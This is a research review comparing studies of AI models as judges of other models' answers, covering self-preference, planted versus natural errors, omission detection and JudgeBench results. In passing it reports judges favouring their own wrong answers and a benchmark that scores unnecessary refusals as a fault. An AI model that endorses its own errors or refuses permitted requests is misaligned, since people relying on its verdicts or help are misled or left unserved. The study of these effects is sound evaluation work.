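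The shared set probably does contain a larger share of faulty keys than the full collection, because every generator is likely to "fail" a problem whose key is wrong. If 2% of the 2,347 maths keys were wrong and 500 problems qualified for the shared set, about 9% of its keys would be wrong. Zhou and colleagues report no audit of the keys, so the true share is unknown, but faulty keys are very unlikely to explain most of the difference. The researchers did recheck apparent mismatches with other matching programs and two language models, to catch correct answers in an unexpected format.

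Answer keys are more debatable in language reasoning. One problem states that platypuses are mammals and asks whether it follows that they are reptiles. The key is "uncertain", presumably because the text never says that a mammal can't be a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B answered "no", as many people would. A generator that gave this answer would be marked wrong, and a judge that agreed with it would be marked as making a false acceptance.

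A more serious problem for the main comparison is that the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, comes from the same family as the strong generator, Qwen3-32B, but the weak generator does not. Some of the increase from 32% to 83% may therefore be due to the similarity effect that Lu and colleagues found.

Verifiers and generators sharing a model family is unlikely to explain the whole decline in error detection, since Zhou and colleagues found it for nearly all verifiers, including those from other families. GPT-4o also rejected a sharply falling share of errors as generators improved. But strong models from different families may still resemble one another, for instance because they learned from similar data, so comparing families doesn't rule out similarity as a cause.

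Final-answer labels also count a response as correct when flawed reasoning happens to reach the right answer. This affects the true positive rate but not the count of false acceptances, because a response with a wrong final answer contains a mistake somewhere, provided the answer key is right. Weak generators probably reach more right answers by luck, especially on multiple-choice questions, which may be one reason judges accepted fewer of their responses that were labeled correct. For anyone who needs sound reasoning, a high true positive rate is weaker evidence of good judging, because some of the accepted responses may have reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

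### A code study with a different result

In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied "counterfeits", their term for wrong programs that look plausible enough to pass a weak check. They collected programs from the code models StarCoder and several sizes of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. They asked these models, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whether each program did what its description required. Half of the programs in each set were correct.

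CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time and accepted many of the counterfeits, while GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time. Counterfeits from two stronger generators (DeepSeek-Coder 33B and CodeLlama 34B) did not differ significantly from those of two weaker ones (CodeLlama 7B and StarCoder) in how hard they were to judge.

The choice of samples could explain this. For HumanEval, a set of simple programming problems, the researchers kept only wrong programs that passed at least 10% of an extended set of tests. This removes many of the blatant errors that should make a weak generator easier to judge. If strong generators are harder to judge mainly because they make fewer blatant errors, removing those errors would also remove the difference. The code study would then be consistent with Zhou and colleagues, and would also indicate that a weak generator's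 subtle errors are as hard to catch as a strong one's.

The filter may also have hidden a difference at the other end. The researchers found some of the extended tests too strict, so they counted a program as correct if it passed all of the original tests and at least 95% of the extended ones. Programs that failed only in a few rare cases therefore counted as correct, and stronger generators may produce more of these near misses.

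But filtering is a weaker explanation for ODEX, a set of problems that use Python libraries. There a wrong program only had to be readable as Python code and shorter than 500 characters, so many obvious mistakes should have remained. (LeetCode, the third set, had programs only from DeepSeek-Coder and so played no part in this comparison.)

The generators may have been too similar. On the HumanEval problems the researchers kept, the two weaker generators succeeded 33% and 37% of the time, and the two stronger ones 42% and 45%. On ODEX, the weaker pair averaged 49% and the stronger pair 47%. The problems also differed between generators, because the researchers kept only those for which a model had produced at least five correct programs and five counterfeits. Most judges were also not far above chance, so they could not do much worse on one generator's errors than on another's.

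Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test other filters. If blatant errors explain the disagreement between the two studies, the gap between weak and strong generators should be wide with no filter and shrink as the filter gets stricter. Testing this would also require generators that differ more in ability than these four did.

On other points, the code study supports the explanation that judges follow a plausible argument instead of checking it. GPT-3.5 accepted a program that only counted opening and closing brackets, although GPT-3.5 handled their order correctly when asked to write the program itself. GPT-4 identified that another program ignored capital letters but accepted it on the assumption that capitals didn't matter, although the program's examples showed that they did.

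The researchers also asked models to predict what a program would output, without showing them its description. For counterfeits, the models often gave the output of the correct program. In one case, the first line returned "false" whenever the input contained a closing bracket. Given such an input, GPT-4 continued as though that line had no effect. It seems to have inferred what the program was for and then read the code accordingly, so an error inside a recognisable solution was easy to miss.

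### When the judge shares the mistake

Gu and colleagues found no evidence that models are worse at judging their own counterfeits than those of other models. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, found the opposite for questions about medical images. They tested six small open-weight models that can read images on five sets of questions about, for example, which organ a scan shows or whether it contains a particular finding.

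When these models checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. This could just mean that the models accept nearly everything, so the researchers gave all six judges the wrong answers of all six models, without naming the source. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. Their statistical model allowed for some judges being more lenient in general and some generators' errors being easier to accept.

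All six judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At these ratios, a judge that accepts 60% of comparable errors from other models would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

A model might prefer its own answers whether or not they are right, for example because of their wording. In a second experiment, the researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong answers and measured how much more often each judge accepted its own.

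| Judge | Odds ratio for own errors (first experiment) | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers, points (second experiment) | Extra acceptance of own correct answers, points (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
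| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

On average, judges' preference for their own answers was 17.6 points when those answers were wrong and 10.5 points when they were correct. The 7.1-point difference is statistically significant, but it varies a lot between judges, and no single judge's odds-ratio contrast remained significant after correction for multiple tests. MedGemma, which had by far the highest odds ratio in the first experiment, showed about the same preference for its right and wrong answers in the second. So a good part of judges' apparent blindness to their own errors may be a general preference for their own answers.

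Shared mistakes still seem to matter a lot. When the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier answer, they corrected only 8% of 1,503 errors. In 76% of cases they repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it. Hiding the response from the judge and comparing answers afterwards helps little if the judge makes the same mistake again.

Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. If the model's new answer differed from the original, the model turned the disagreement into a specific question about the image. It then answered that question without seeing either answer, and the original answer stood only if the new observation supported it. Averaged over the five datasets, this check accepted 40% of wrong answers, compared with 73% for ordinary verification. The published averages imply that it also accepted fewer correct answers, 62% compared with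 84%, so part of the improvement came from being stricter. Balanced accuracy rose by about six points, to 61%.

The medical study tests whether models share errors, not whether strong generators' errors are harder to catch. But it suggests that the judges in Zhou and colleagues' study may have accepted strong generators' wrong answers because they would have given the same answers themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because the judges also missed errors on problems they almost always solved. To separate the two causes, researchers could record the judge's own answer to each problem and compare how often it accepts wrong answers when it makes the same mistake as the generator, makes a different one, or gets the problem right.

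## Tests with planted and catalogued errors

When researchers plant errors in good responses, they know what is wrong, but the errors may be unrealistic. In the counting problem, a researcher could delete the nine numbers with a repeated zero from the correct solution and change the total from 243 to 234.

A careless edit can make a planted error too easy to catch. If the researcher deleted the nine numbers but left the total at 243, the sum would no longer add up, and a judge could reject the solution for that reason alone.

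### From whole paragraphs to single words

For one test in their benchmark KUDGE, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024, *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*) planted factual errors in Korean responses that people had rated above 4 out of 5. An annotator changed single words, sentences or whole paragraphs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then graded each response and explained the grade.

| What the annotator changed | Responses | GPT-4o named the error | Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the error |
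|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentences | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Paragraphs | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the gap between words and paragraphs is too wide to be chance. Three reviewers checked all 88 altered responses, and Son and colleagues dropped the 34 in which the reviewers couldn't identify the error. The test therefore leaves out the subtlest errors, and the ones the judges missed were mostly errors that people could see.

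The judges did much better when they saw the original response beside the altered one. GPT-4o named the error in 26 of the 54 pairs and Claude in 32, up from 9 each. A judge given two nearly identical texts can look for the difference, which a verifier reading one response can't do. Two reward models preferred the original in only 43% and 39% of pairs, though with 54 pairs neither figure is clearly below chance.

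Counting only the errors a judge points out may understate how many it notices. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models wrote court rulings after reading a lawyer's argument that contained a planted error. They adopted the error in 2.9% of rulings but explicitly corrected it in only 9%. Telling the models that they had a duty to correct such errors raised the correction rate to 25% overall, and from 53% to 84% for Claude Opus 5. A judge that doesn't mention an error hasn't necessarily accepted it, though it may have reached the right ruling without checking the argument.

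### Four types of error

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, planted errors on a much larger scale. They took correct answers to 2,092 questions in medicine, law, science, logic, mathematics and general knowledge, and had GPT-4o write a flawed version of each. The flawed answers are split evenly among four types of error: fabricating a fact, reversing a logical relationship such as cause and effect, turning a qualified statement into an absolute one, and omitting an essential condition, such as a case in which a treatment is unsafe.

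Seven judges read each pair in both orders. The first four columns below give their accuracy averaged over the two orders. The last two give the share of items they got right in both orders and the share they got right both before and after GPT-4o padded the flawed answer to about twice its length.

| Judge | Fabricated fact | Reversed logic | Overclaim | Omission | Both orders | With and without padding |
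|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 86% | 95% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% | 91% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 99% | 99% | 94% | 88% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 87% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 93% | 97% | 95% | 71% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 95% | 97% | 94% | 73% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 88% | 94% | 95% | 61% | 51% |

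Most judges caught most errors, and strong judges outperformed weak ones most clearly on fabricated facts. The pattern reversed for omissions, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 came last and GPT-4o-mini tied for first. Li and colleagues conclude that a judge's overall accuracy doesn't predict how well it detects omissions.

A bias toward longer answers might explain part of this reversal. Deleting a condition probably makes an answer shorter, so a judge with this bias would tend to pick the complete answer even without detecting the omission. The three judges that padding misled most often are also the weakest overall, and each scored 94% or 95% on omissions.

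Omissions are much harder to catch without a complete answer for comparison. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had judges score medical notes one at a time against a transcript of the consultation. Across eight judge designs, notes with added or altered content scored below the intact version 79% to 94% of the time. Notes that lacked a fact scored below it only 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. In Li and colleagues' test, by contrast, the judges could see the missing condition in the other answer.

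### Two ways to make the test harder

Because most scores were close to 100%, Li and colleagues built two harder subsets. Hard-Empirical contains the 245 items that at least one of the seven judges got wrong when the correct answer came first.

This selection is circular, because the judges' own mistakes determine which items they are tested on. Suppose seven equally good judges each err on a random 5% of items. About 30% of the items would enter the subset, and each judge would be right on only 83% of those. An eighth judge of the same quality, not used in the selection, would still be right on 95%. Scores on the subset therefore understate the accuracy of the judges used to select it, and depend on which other judges were used.

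The subset suggests that omissions often affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts too little to outweigh a bias toward the first answer. Only 39 omission items led any judge to fail when the correct answer came first. Sonnet's 86% accuracy over both orders means about 146 wrong verdicts out of 1,046, so at least 100 of them must have occurred when the correct answer came second.

For the other subset, Hard-Constructed, Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the wrong one, leaving the planted error in place. Both answers in each of the resulting 139 pairs have visible imperfections, and the pairs were selected without regard to any judge's mistakes.

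| Judge | Fabricated fact: Hard-Empirical | Fabricated fact: Hard-Constructed | Omission: Hard-Empirical | Omission: Hard-Constructed | Both orders: Hard-Empirical | Both orders: Hard-Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.4% | 80.8% | 59.2% | 36.7% | 86.0% | 71.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% | 76.9% | 70.5% | 33.3% | 73.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 66.7% | 61.5% | 38.3% | 62.3% | 65.7% |
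| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.3% | 71.8% | 56.4% | 38.3% | 63.4% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 56.4% | 66.7% | 56.7% | 34.7% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 42.3% | 64.1% | 36.7% | 25.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 26.9% | 62.8% | 51.7% | 14.8% | 38.8% |

Overall accuracy on Hard-Constructed ranges from 51.1% for GPT-4o-mini to 76.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On omissions, GPT-4o-mini's 51.7% is one of the two best scores, though it is close to chance. Five judges scored below 40% on omissions, so something may have drawn them towards the incomplete answer, perhaps the true statements that Gemini had added. However, there are only 30 omission items, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only one of those five judges whose confidence interval excludes 50%.

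Hard-Constructed also lacks some of the certainty that is the main advantage of planting errors. A judge has to weigh a missing condition against a minor flaw and some extra information, and the prompt asks only which answer is better overall. The quality checks Li and colleagues describe don't include asking people which altered answer they would prefer, so some of the "wrong" verdicts may be reasonable.

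Difficulty also depends on which model plants the errors. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers for 200 of the questions, with the same instructions and correct answers. GPT-4o rated these errors about as subtle as its own, yet every judge did worse on them, by 17.8 points on average and by up to 40 points on fabricated facts. The judges ranked in much the same order for every error type except omissions. A planted-error test can therefore show which judge is better at catching a given type of error, but a judge's accuracy on the test is a poor guide to how well it will catch errors from another source.

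### Flaws in longer conversations

When two responses differ in only one sentence, a judge can locate the error by comparing them. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having GPT-5.5 write two separate conversations about the same document. In one, the assistant commits a single fault in one turn, such as contradicting itself or guessing what an ambiguous question means. In the other, it handles a similar situation well. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the faulty turn and the type of fault.

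A model asked to include a particular flaw may not do so. GPT-5.5 also checked the material and rejected 379 of 1,200 pairs, for instance because the flaw was missing or the conversation contained unsupported claims. Further filtering left 652 pairs.

Tang and colleagues used the Elo system from chess to rate 21 judges and all the pairs on a single scale. A judge "beats" a pair by identifying its flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 is rated 1510. The median pair in which the assistant should have asked for clarification is rated 1525, which gives Opus a 48% chance of full credit. The median pair with a fabricated answer is rated 849, which gives Opus a 98% chance. Fabrications were hard for the weaker judges in Li and colleagues' test, but in Tang and colleagues' test a judge can check them against the document.

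The weaker judges labelled too many faults as "evasion", meaning a vague reply that avoids the question. The worst case was 41.6 percentage points above the true share. The weakest judges also underreported missing clarifications by about 15 points and unnecessary refusals by about 18. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was within 2 points of the true share for every type of fault.

Tang and colleagues argue that weak judges mainly have trouble telling types of fault apart, rather than detecting that something is wrong. But the ranking of judges barely changed when the researchers stopped scoring the type of fault (a rank correlation of 0.968), so the weak judges must also have been worse at picking the better conversation or finding the faulty turn.

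Some of the hardest pairs were hard because their labels were doubtful. Tang and colleagues examined 120 pairs themselves and found 17 to be ambiguous or mislabelled, mostly among those with the highest difficulty ratings. Eleven of the 17 involved a missing clarification, also the hardest type for the judges. People may disagree about whether a question was ambiguous enough to need one. The researchers removed the most difficult 5% of pairs because of the doubtful labels. The same problem could affect any subset chosen because judges fail on it.

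The model that writes the errors may also be better at finding them. GPT-5.5 ranked second among the judges on pairs it wrote itself but seventh on pairs written by Claude Opus 4.7, while Opus ranked eleventh on GPT-5.5's pairs and third on its own. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4o planted the errors but came sixth of seven, so it had no obvious advantage.

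### Errors that models make unprompted

Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, argued that artificial mistakes cannot test error detection in realistic settings. Their benchmark, ReaLMistake, contains 900 responses that GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B wrote without being told to make mistakes. The two models had to write maths problems to a specification, check claims against evidence or decide whether questions were answerable. Experts labelled whether each response contained an error, and twelve models tried to do the same.

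The study reports recall, the share of wrong responses that a judge rejects (the true negative rate), and precision, the share of rejected responses that are wrong. Stronger judges had higher precision but lower recall. When assessing GPT-4's claim checks, Llama 2 70B rejected 83% of the wrong responses, while a newer version of GPT-4 rejected only 12%.

Llama had higher recall than GPT-4 mostly because it was stricter. Its precision was 62%, and 63% of all the responses were wrong, so it rejected correct responses at about the same rate as wrong ones. GPT-4's precision was 95%, so it rarely rejected a correct response, but it missed nearly all the errors. Listing "error" first among the options in the prompt raised recall by 16 or 27 points on average, depending on the wording.

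The newer GPT-4 also caught a smaller share of these natural errors when they came from a stronger generator. It rejected 87%, 55% and 62% of Llama 2's wrong responses on the three tasks, but only 60%, 12% and 13% of the older GPT-4's. Zhou and colleagues later found a similar drop. Claude 3 Opus showed such a drop only on the maths problems. On the other two tasks, it caught a larger share of the older GPT-4's errors than of Llama 2's. The newer GPT-4 may therefore have missed some errors because it makes the same mistakes as its predecessor.

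Later studies don't support a general rule that better models catch fewer errors. Zhou and colleagues found that judges that solved more problems were usually better verifiers, and in the court experiment Claude Opus 5 corrected errors far more often than the other models. But in *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering reasoning, each judge on a panel still accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it read, excluding those in responses from Llama 3.1 70B.

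Other recent results look much better. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of AI judges caught 87% of the faults that researchers had inserted into records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The rate may be higher because these faults were easier to catch rather than because the judges have improved.

### Are planted errors easier to catch?

Three studies include both planted errors and errors from another source, and in all three the planted errors were easier to catch. The engineering judges flagged at most about a third of planted conceptual errors, but they rejected only 3% to 10% of natural incorrect steps. The two tests used different procedures, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

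In the study of medical notes, one judge scored the flawed note below the sound one 93.9% of the time with errors the researchers devised and 82.7% of the time with errors curated by physicians. The curated errors aren't necessarily ones a model made unprompted, so the gap may be between two kinds of artificial error.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, inserted 1,164 contradictions into AI conference papers. Every automated review system they tested did worse on real mistakes than on the planted ones. People who read 50 of the planted passages found that 34% didn't follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences, which might have made some of the errors easier to find. But the real mistakes came from other papers and may have been harder to find for other reasons too.

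Planted errors can look natural and still differ from the errors people make. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), a model wrote faulty programs in the style of students, and annotators thought humans had written 84% of them. But about two thirds of the model's errors were faulty conditions or boundary values, while the students' errors were more varied and often fitted no standard category. A judge could do well on the model's programs and still miss many of the errors students make.

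Planted errors can closely match a model's own errors when the task is narrow. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the planted errors in long multiplication covered nearly all the calculation errors that the trained model made itself. An open-ended argument can go wrong in far more ways than a multiplication can, and researchers would have to know which of them are common before they could plant a realistic mixture.

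Planted errors may also be easier to catch because the judge is less likely to make the same errors itself. A model that plants an error usually starts from a correct answer and deliberately changes it. A model makes a natural error while attempting the task, and the judge may make the same one, as often happened in Jin and colleagues' study. A test with planted errors would largely miss false acceptances that happen for this reason.

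Tests with planted errors are most convincing when only one thing changes. They support the claims that small factual changes are harder to catch than large ones, that omissions are harder to catch than additions when a judge scores each response separately, and that errors are easier to find when the judge also sees a correct version. They can't establish how often judges miss a strong model's errors, because changing only who or what planted the errors moved accuracy by as much as 40 points.

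Researchers could combine the two approaches by copying natural errors, such as those mathematicians identify in flawed proofs, into otherwise correct responses. If judges caught the copied errors more often than the originals, the text around the originals would be part of the reason they are hard to detect. If judges missed both equally often, the difficulty would lie in the errors themselves.

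## Correct and incorrect answers from the same strong model

JudgeBench, the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, uses a strong model's own errors instead of planted ones. Each item pairs a correct and an incorrect answer that one model gave to the same question.

### Building the pairs

The questions come from existing tests that a program can mark: college exam questions with up to ten options (MMLU-Pro), reasoning puzzles and competition maths (LiveBench), and programming contests (LiveCodeBench). GPT-4o answered 1,400 of the exam questions five times each. Tan and colleagues removed every question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong. From the remaining 347 questions, they drew 154 pairs, 11 for each of 14 disciplines. The full set has 350 pairs, including 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

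The recipe assumes that if a model can't answer a question consistently, it will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Using one model for both answers also removes several shortcuts. If the wrong answer came from a weaker model, it might be easy to spot, or the judge might recognise the better model's style. In JudgeBench, correct answers average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561, so a judge that always picked the longer answer would probably score close to 50%.

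Some answers failed the automatic marking only because of their format. In one case, GPT-4o had to repeat the letter of its answer five times and wrote "IIIIi". A judge could have rejected such an answer for the slip alone, so Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers and dropped those on which it disagreed with the automatic marking. This removed about 2% of GPT-4o's exam answers.

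JudgeBench's selection rule favours errors that GPT-4o makes only some of the time. If GPT-4o gets a question right half of the time, five attempts have a 94% chance of including both a right and a wrong answer. The chance is 41% if it gets the question right 10% of the time, and zero if it never does. JudgeBench therefore leaves out the mistakes that GPT-4o makes every time, which may be the ones that a similar judge is most likely to share. The same rule excludes some questions with faulty answer keys, because a model that always gives the true answer to such a question is marked wrong on every attempt.

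### The original scores

Under Tan and colleagues' two-order scoring, GPT-4o scored 50.9% when asked only to choose between the two responses. Its score rose to 56.6% when it was instructed to write its own answer first, compare both responses with that answer and correct any mistakes it found. With 350 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about five points.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% with the stronger prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, did better when it reasoned for longer, scoring 70.6% at its low reasoning setting, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. At the high setting, it got all 42 coding pairs right.

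Several judges scored well below 50%, but that doesn't mean they preferred wrong answers. Prometheus 2, a small model trained for judging, scored 34.9%, counting only the pairs it judged correctly in both orders. It contradicted itself on 52.3% of pairs when the order changed, and it was right on almost three quarters of the rest. If a judge never calls a tie, it is right in one of the two orders whenever it contradicts itself, so its accuracy averaged over both orders is its score plus half its rate of contradiction. For Prometheus 2, that comes to about 61%.

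Mistral 7B, which had no special training for the task, had the most extreme scores. With the plain prompt, it chose the first response in 624 of 700 verdicts and the second in at most 76. Being right on a pair in both orders requires choosing the second response once, so it could have been right in both orders on at most 76 of the 350 pairs, or 22%. It scored 7.4%. With the stronger prompt, it called a tie in 618 of 700 verdicts and scored 6.6%.

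Models often judged pairs about as accurately as they answered the questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3%. Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated, but the scores differed widely in some subjects. On coding, Claude solved 88.1% of the problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly. On maths, GPT-4o solved 58.9% and judged 75.0%. The two scores also aren't directly comparable, because guessing succeeds far more often with two responses than with ten options. GPT-4o's solving score also depends on how the questions were chosen, since it sometimes gets each of them right and sometimes wrong.

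### Pairs made from Claude's answers

Using GPT-4o as the only generator could put it at a disadvantage as a judge. To test this, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers.

| Judge | Score on GPT-4o's pairs | Score on Claude's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Tan and colleagues infer that each model has more trouble judging pairs of its own answers, and that Claude's pairs are harder in general because Claude is the stronger reasoner.

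The evidence for the first effect is good. Claude lost 19.5 points and GPT-4o lost 2.7, but both judges should have lost about the same number if Claude's pairs were harder for everyone. The difference of 16.8 points is about three times its standard error, even treating the four scores as independent.

The evidence that a stronger generator makes harder pairs is weaker. If judging its own pairs lowers each model's score by the same amount, the four scores imply that this drop is 8.4 points and that Claude's pairs are 11.1 points harder than GPT-4o's. But if only Claude has trouble with its own pairs, its drop is 16.8 points and its pairs are only 2.7 points harder, which is within the margin of error. The four scores are consistent with both assumptions. Judges from outside both families would give a cleaner estimate. Tan and colleagues did try other models on both sets, but they stress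 that the gaps between those judges stayed similar, which is little evidence of how far all their scores fell.

Claude's pairs also include a larger share of knowledge questions (57%, compared with 44% of GPT-4o's), on which most judges did relatively badly. Reweighting the original scores to match Claude's mix lowers Claude's score by only half a point and GPT-4o's by about one point, so the mix of subjects explains very little of the drop in Claude's score.

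Differences between the questions within each subject are harder to rule out. Claude's set consists of questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so it might judge answers to them badly whoever wrote them. Suppose it works out each question again before choosing and gets the right answer 60% of the time, independently in each order. It would then be right in both orders on only 36% of pairs, even if it were no worse at spotting its own mistakes than another model's. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have Claude judge GPT-4o's right and wrong answers to the questions in Claude's set. If it still scored around 45%, the questions would explain the low score.

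By contrast, the two models that planted errors for Tang and colleagues ranked higher on the pairs they had made, perhaps because a model that inserts an error on request can recognize it as one, whereas Claude presumably couldn't identify which of its exam answers were wrong.

### When the answers come from different models

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested judges on pairs of answers that could come from different models. They used eight open-weight models both to write the answers and to judge them, on three sets of maths problems: school word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice algebra (AQUA-RAT) and competition problems (MATH). The judge had to say whether both answers were correct, neither was, only the first was, or only the second was. Guessing among these four verdicts would be right 25% of the time.

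The best judges were right more than 95% of the time when both answers were correct, but when exactly one was correct, no judge did better than about 80% on any of the three problem sets. Llama 3.1 70B, the best judge overall, reached 78% on the school problems, 66% on the algebra problems and 72% on the competition problems. The judges did worst when both answers were wrong.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks because two correct answers to a maths problem normally agree, so a judge could treat agreement as a sign that both are right. When the two answers agreed, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right verdict on 95% of the school problems but only 79% of the competition problems, where models more often agree on a wrong answer.

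This also makes strong generators seem easy to judge. Judges scored highest when both answers came from Qwen 2.5 72B, the best of the eight models at solving the problems. But the two answers were often both correct, which is the easiest case to judge, so the score doesn't show that judges could tell Qwen's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

Judges also tended to choose the answer from the better model, even though they weren't told which model had written it. When only the better model was right, some judges chose correctly nearly every time. When only the weaker model was right, their accuracy was often below 20%, which is worse than guessing.

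A judge's average accuracy can hide such a preference. Suppose one generator is right on 85% of problems and another on 60%, independently of each other. Only the better one is right on 34% of problems, and only the weaker one on 9%. A judge that chose correctly on 95% of the first group and 20% of the second would be right on 79% of the problems where exactly one answer was correct. A judge that always chose the better model's answer without checking either would also be right on 79%, but it would have to guess on pairs from a single model.

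Stephan and colleagues suspect that better models write more convincingly. They support this by showing that simple features of language, such as sequences of parts of speech, could predict 70% to 75% of verdicts. But a problem that a weak model gets right and a strong one gets wrong is unusual. It may contain a trick that also misleads the judge, or its answer key may be wrong. Either would lower the judge's accuracy even if style had no effect.

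Stephan and colleagues found that judges could reliably identify the better of two models but couldn't reliably improve accuracy by choosing between their answers. It was more useful to have the judge solve the problem itself and take a majority vote over all three answers. This practical advice fits Tan and colleagues' comparison of solving and judging.

### JudgeBench in 2026

The original JudgeBench scores are badly out of date. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, made by nine providers, on JudgeBench, MT-Bench and RewardBench (a collection of preferred and rejected responses). The table shows nine of the judges, ranked by kappa among all 21. Exact match is the share of verdicts that agree with the answer key, with each pair shown in one order.

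| Judge | Exact match, JudgeBench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Verdict changed with order, JudgeBench | Rank on JudgeBench | Rank on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 2.2% | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 0.841 | 2.0% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 0.782 | 8.5% | 3 | 4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 86.8% | 0.715 | 15.6% | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1% | 0.653 | 16.4% | 7 | 15 |
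| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 0.606 | 10.5% | 9 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.1% | 0.545 | 18.8% | 13 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6% | 0.325 | 38.0% | 17 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 0.283 | 25.3% | 20 | 5 |

Gemini has the higher exact match but Opus has the higher kappa, probably because exact match leaves out pairs the judge called a tie. The tie rates, calculated from the two figures, are about 5% for Gemini and about 2% for Opus.

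Exact match is a more lenient measure than the one Tan and colleagues used, because a judge needs to be right in only one order of the two answers. Subtracting half the rate at which verdicts change when the order is swapped roughly converts an exact-match score to theirs. For GPT-4o-mini the result is 48.6%, close to the 50.0% that Tan and colleagues measured. For Opus and Gemini it is about 95%, or a few points less if their ties count as errors, which is still far above o3-mini's 80.9%.

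They achieved this with little or no extended reasoning, which Norman and colleagues suppressed to make the judges comparable and keep verdicts from being cut off. Given how much o3-mini gained from reasoning for longer, GPT-5.4 in particular might do much better than 81.2% in normal use. GPT-5.4 may also share some of the mistakes of GPT-4o, which wrote the pairs, and this would put it at a disadvantage against judges from other companies.

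Not all newer models score as highly. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on a quarter of a set of 617 JudgeBench pairs. The full set is nearly as large as the GPT-4o and Claude sets combined. Kimi K3 scored 93.5% and Qwen3.6-27B 90.9%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 71.4%.

### Why the ranking changes

Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, and MiniMax M2.7 rose 12 places. These shifts are partly because MT-Bench barely separates the judges. The average gap in kappa between neighbouring judges is less than 0.01, so a small chance difference can move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, the kappas range from 0.271 to 0.875. Llama's high rank on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that it predicts experts' preferences well, but its low rank on JudgeBench reflects a large gap between it and higher-ranked judges in picking correct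 answers.

Successive OpenAI models show the same contrast. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606. On MT-Bench it went from 0.451 to 0.451 to 0.457. Someone who looked only at MT-Bench would conclude that OpenAI's judges had hardly improved in two years. (GPT-4o's low starting point on JudgeBench is partly due to its having written the pairs.)

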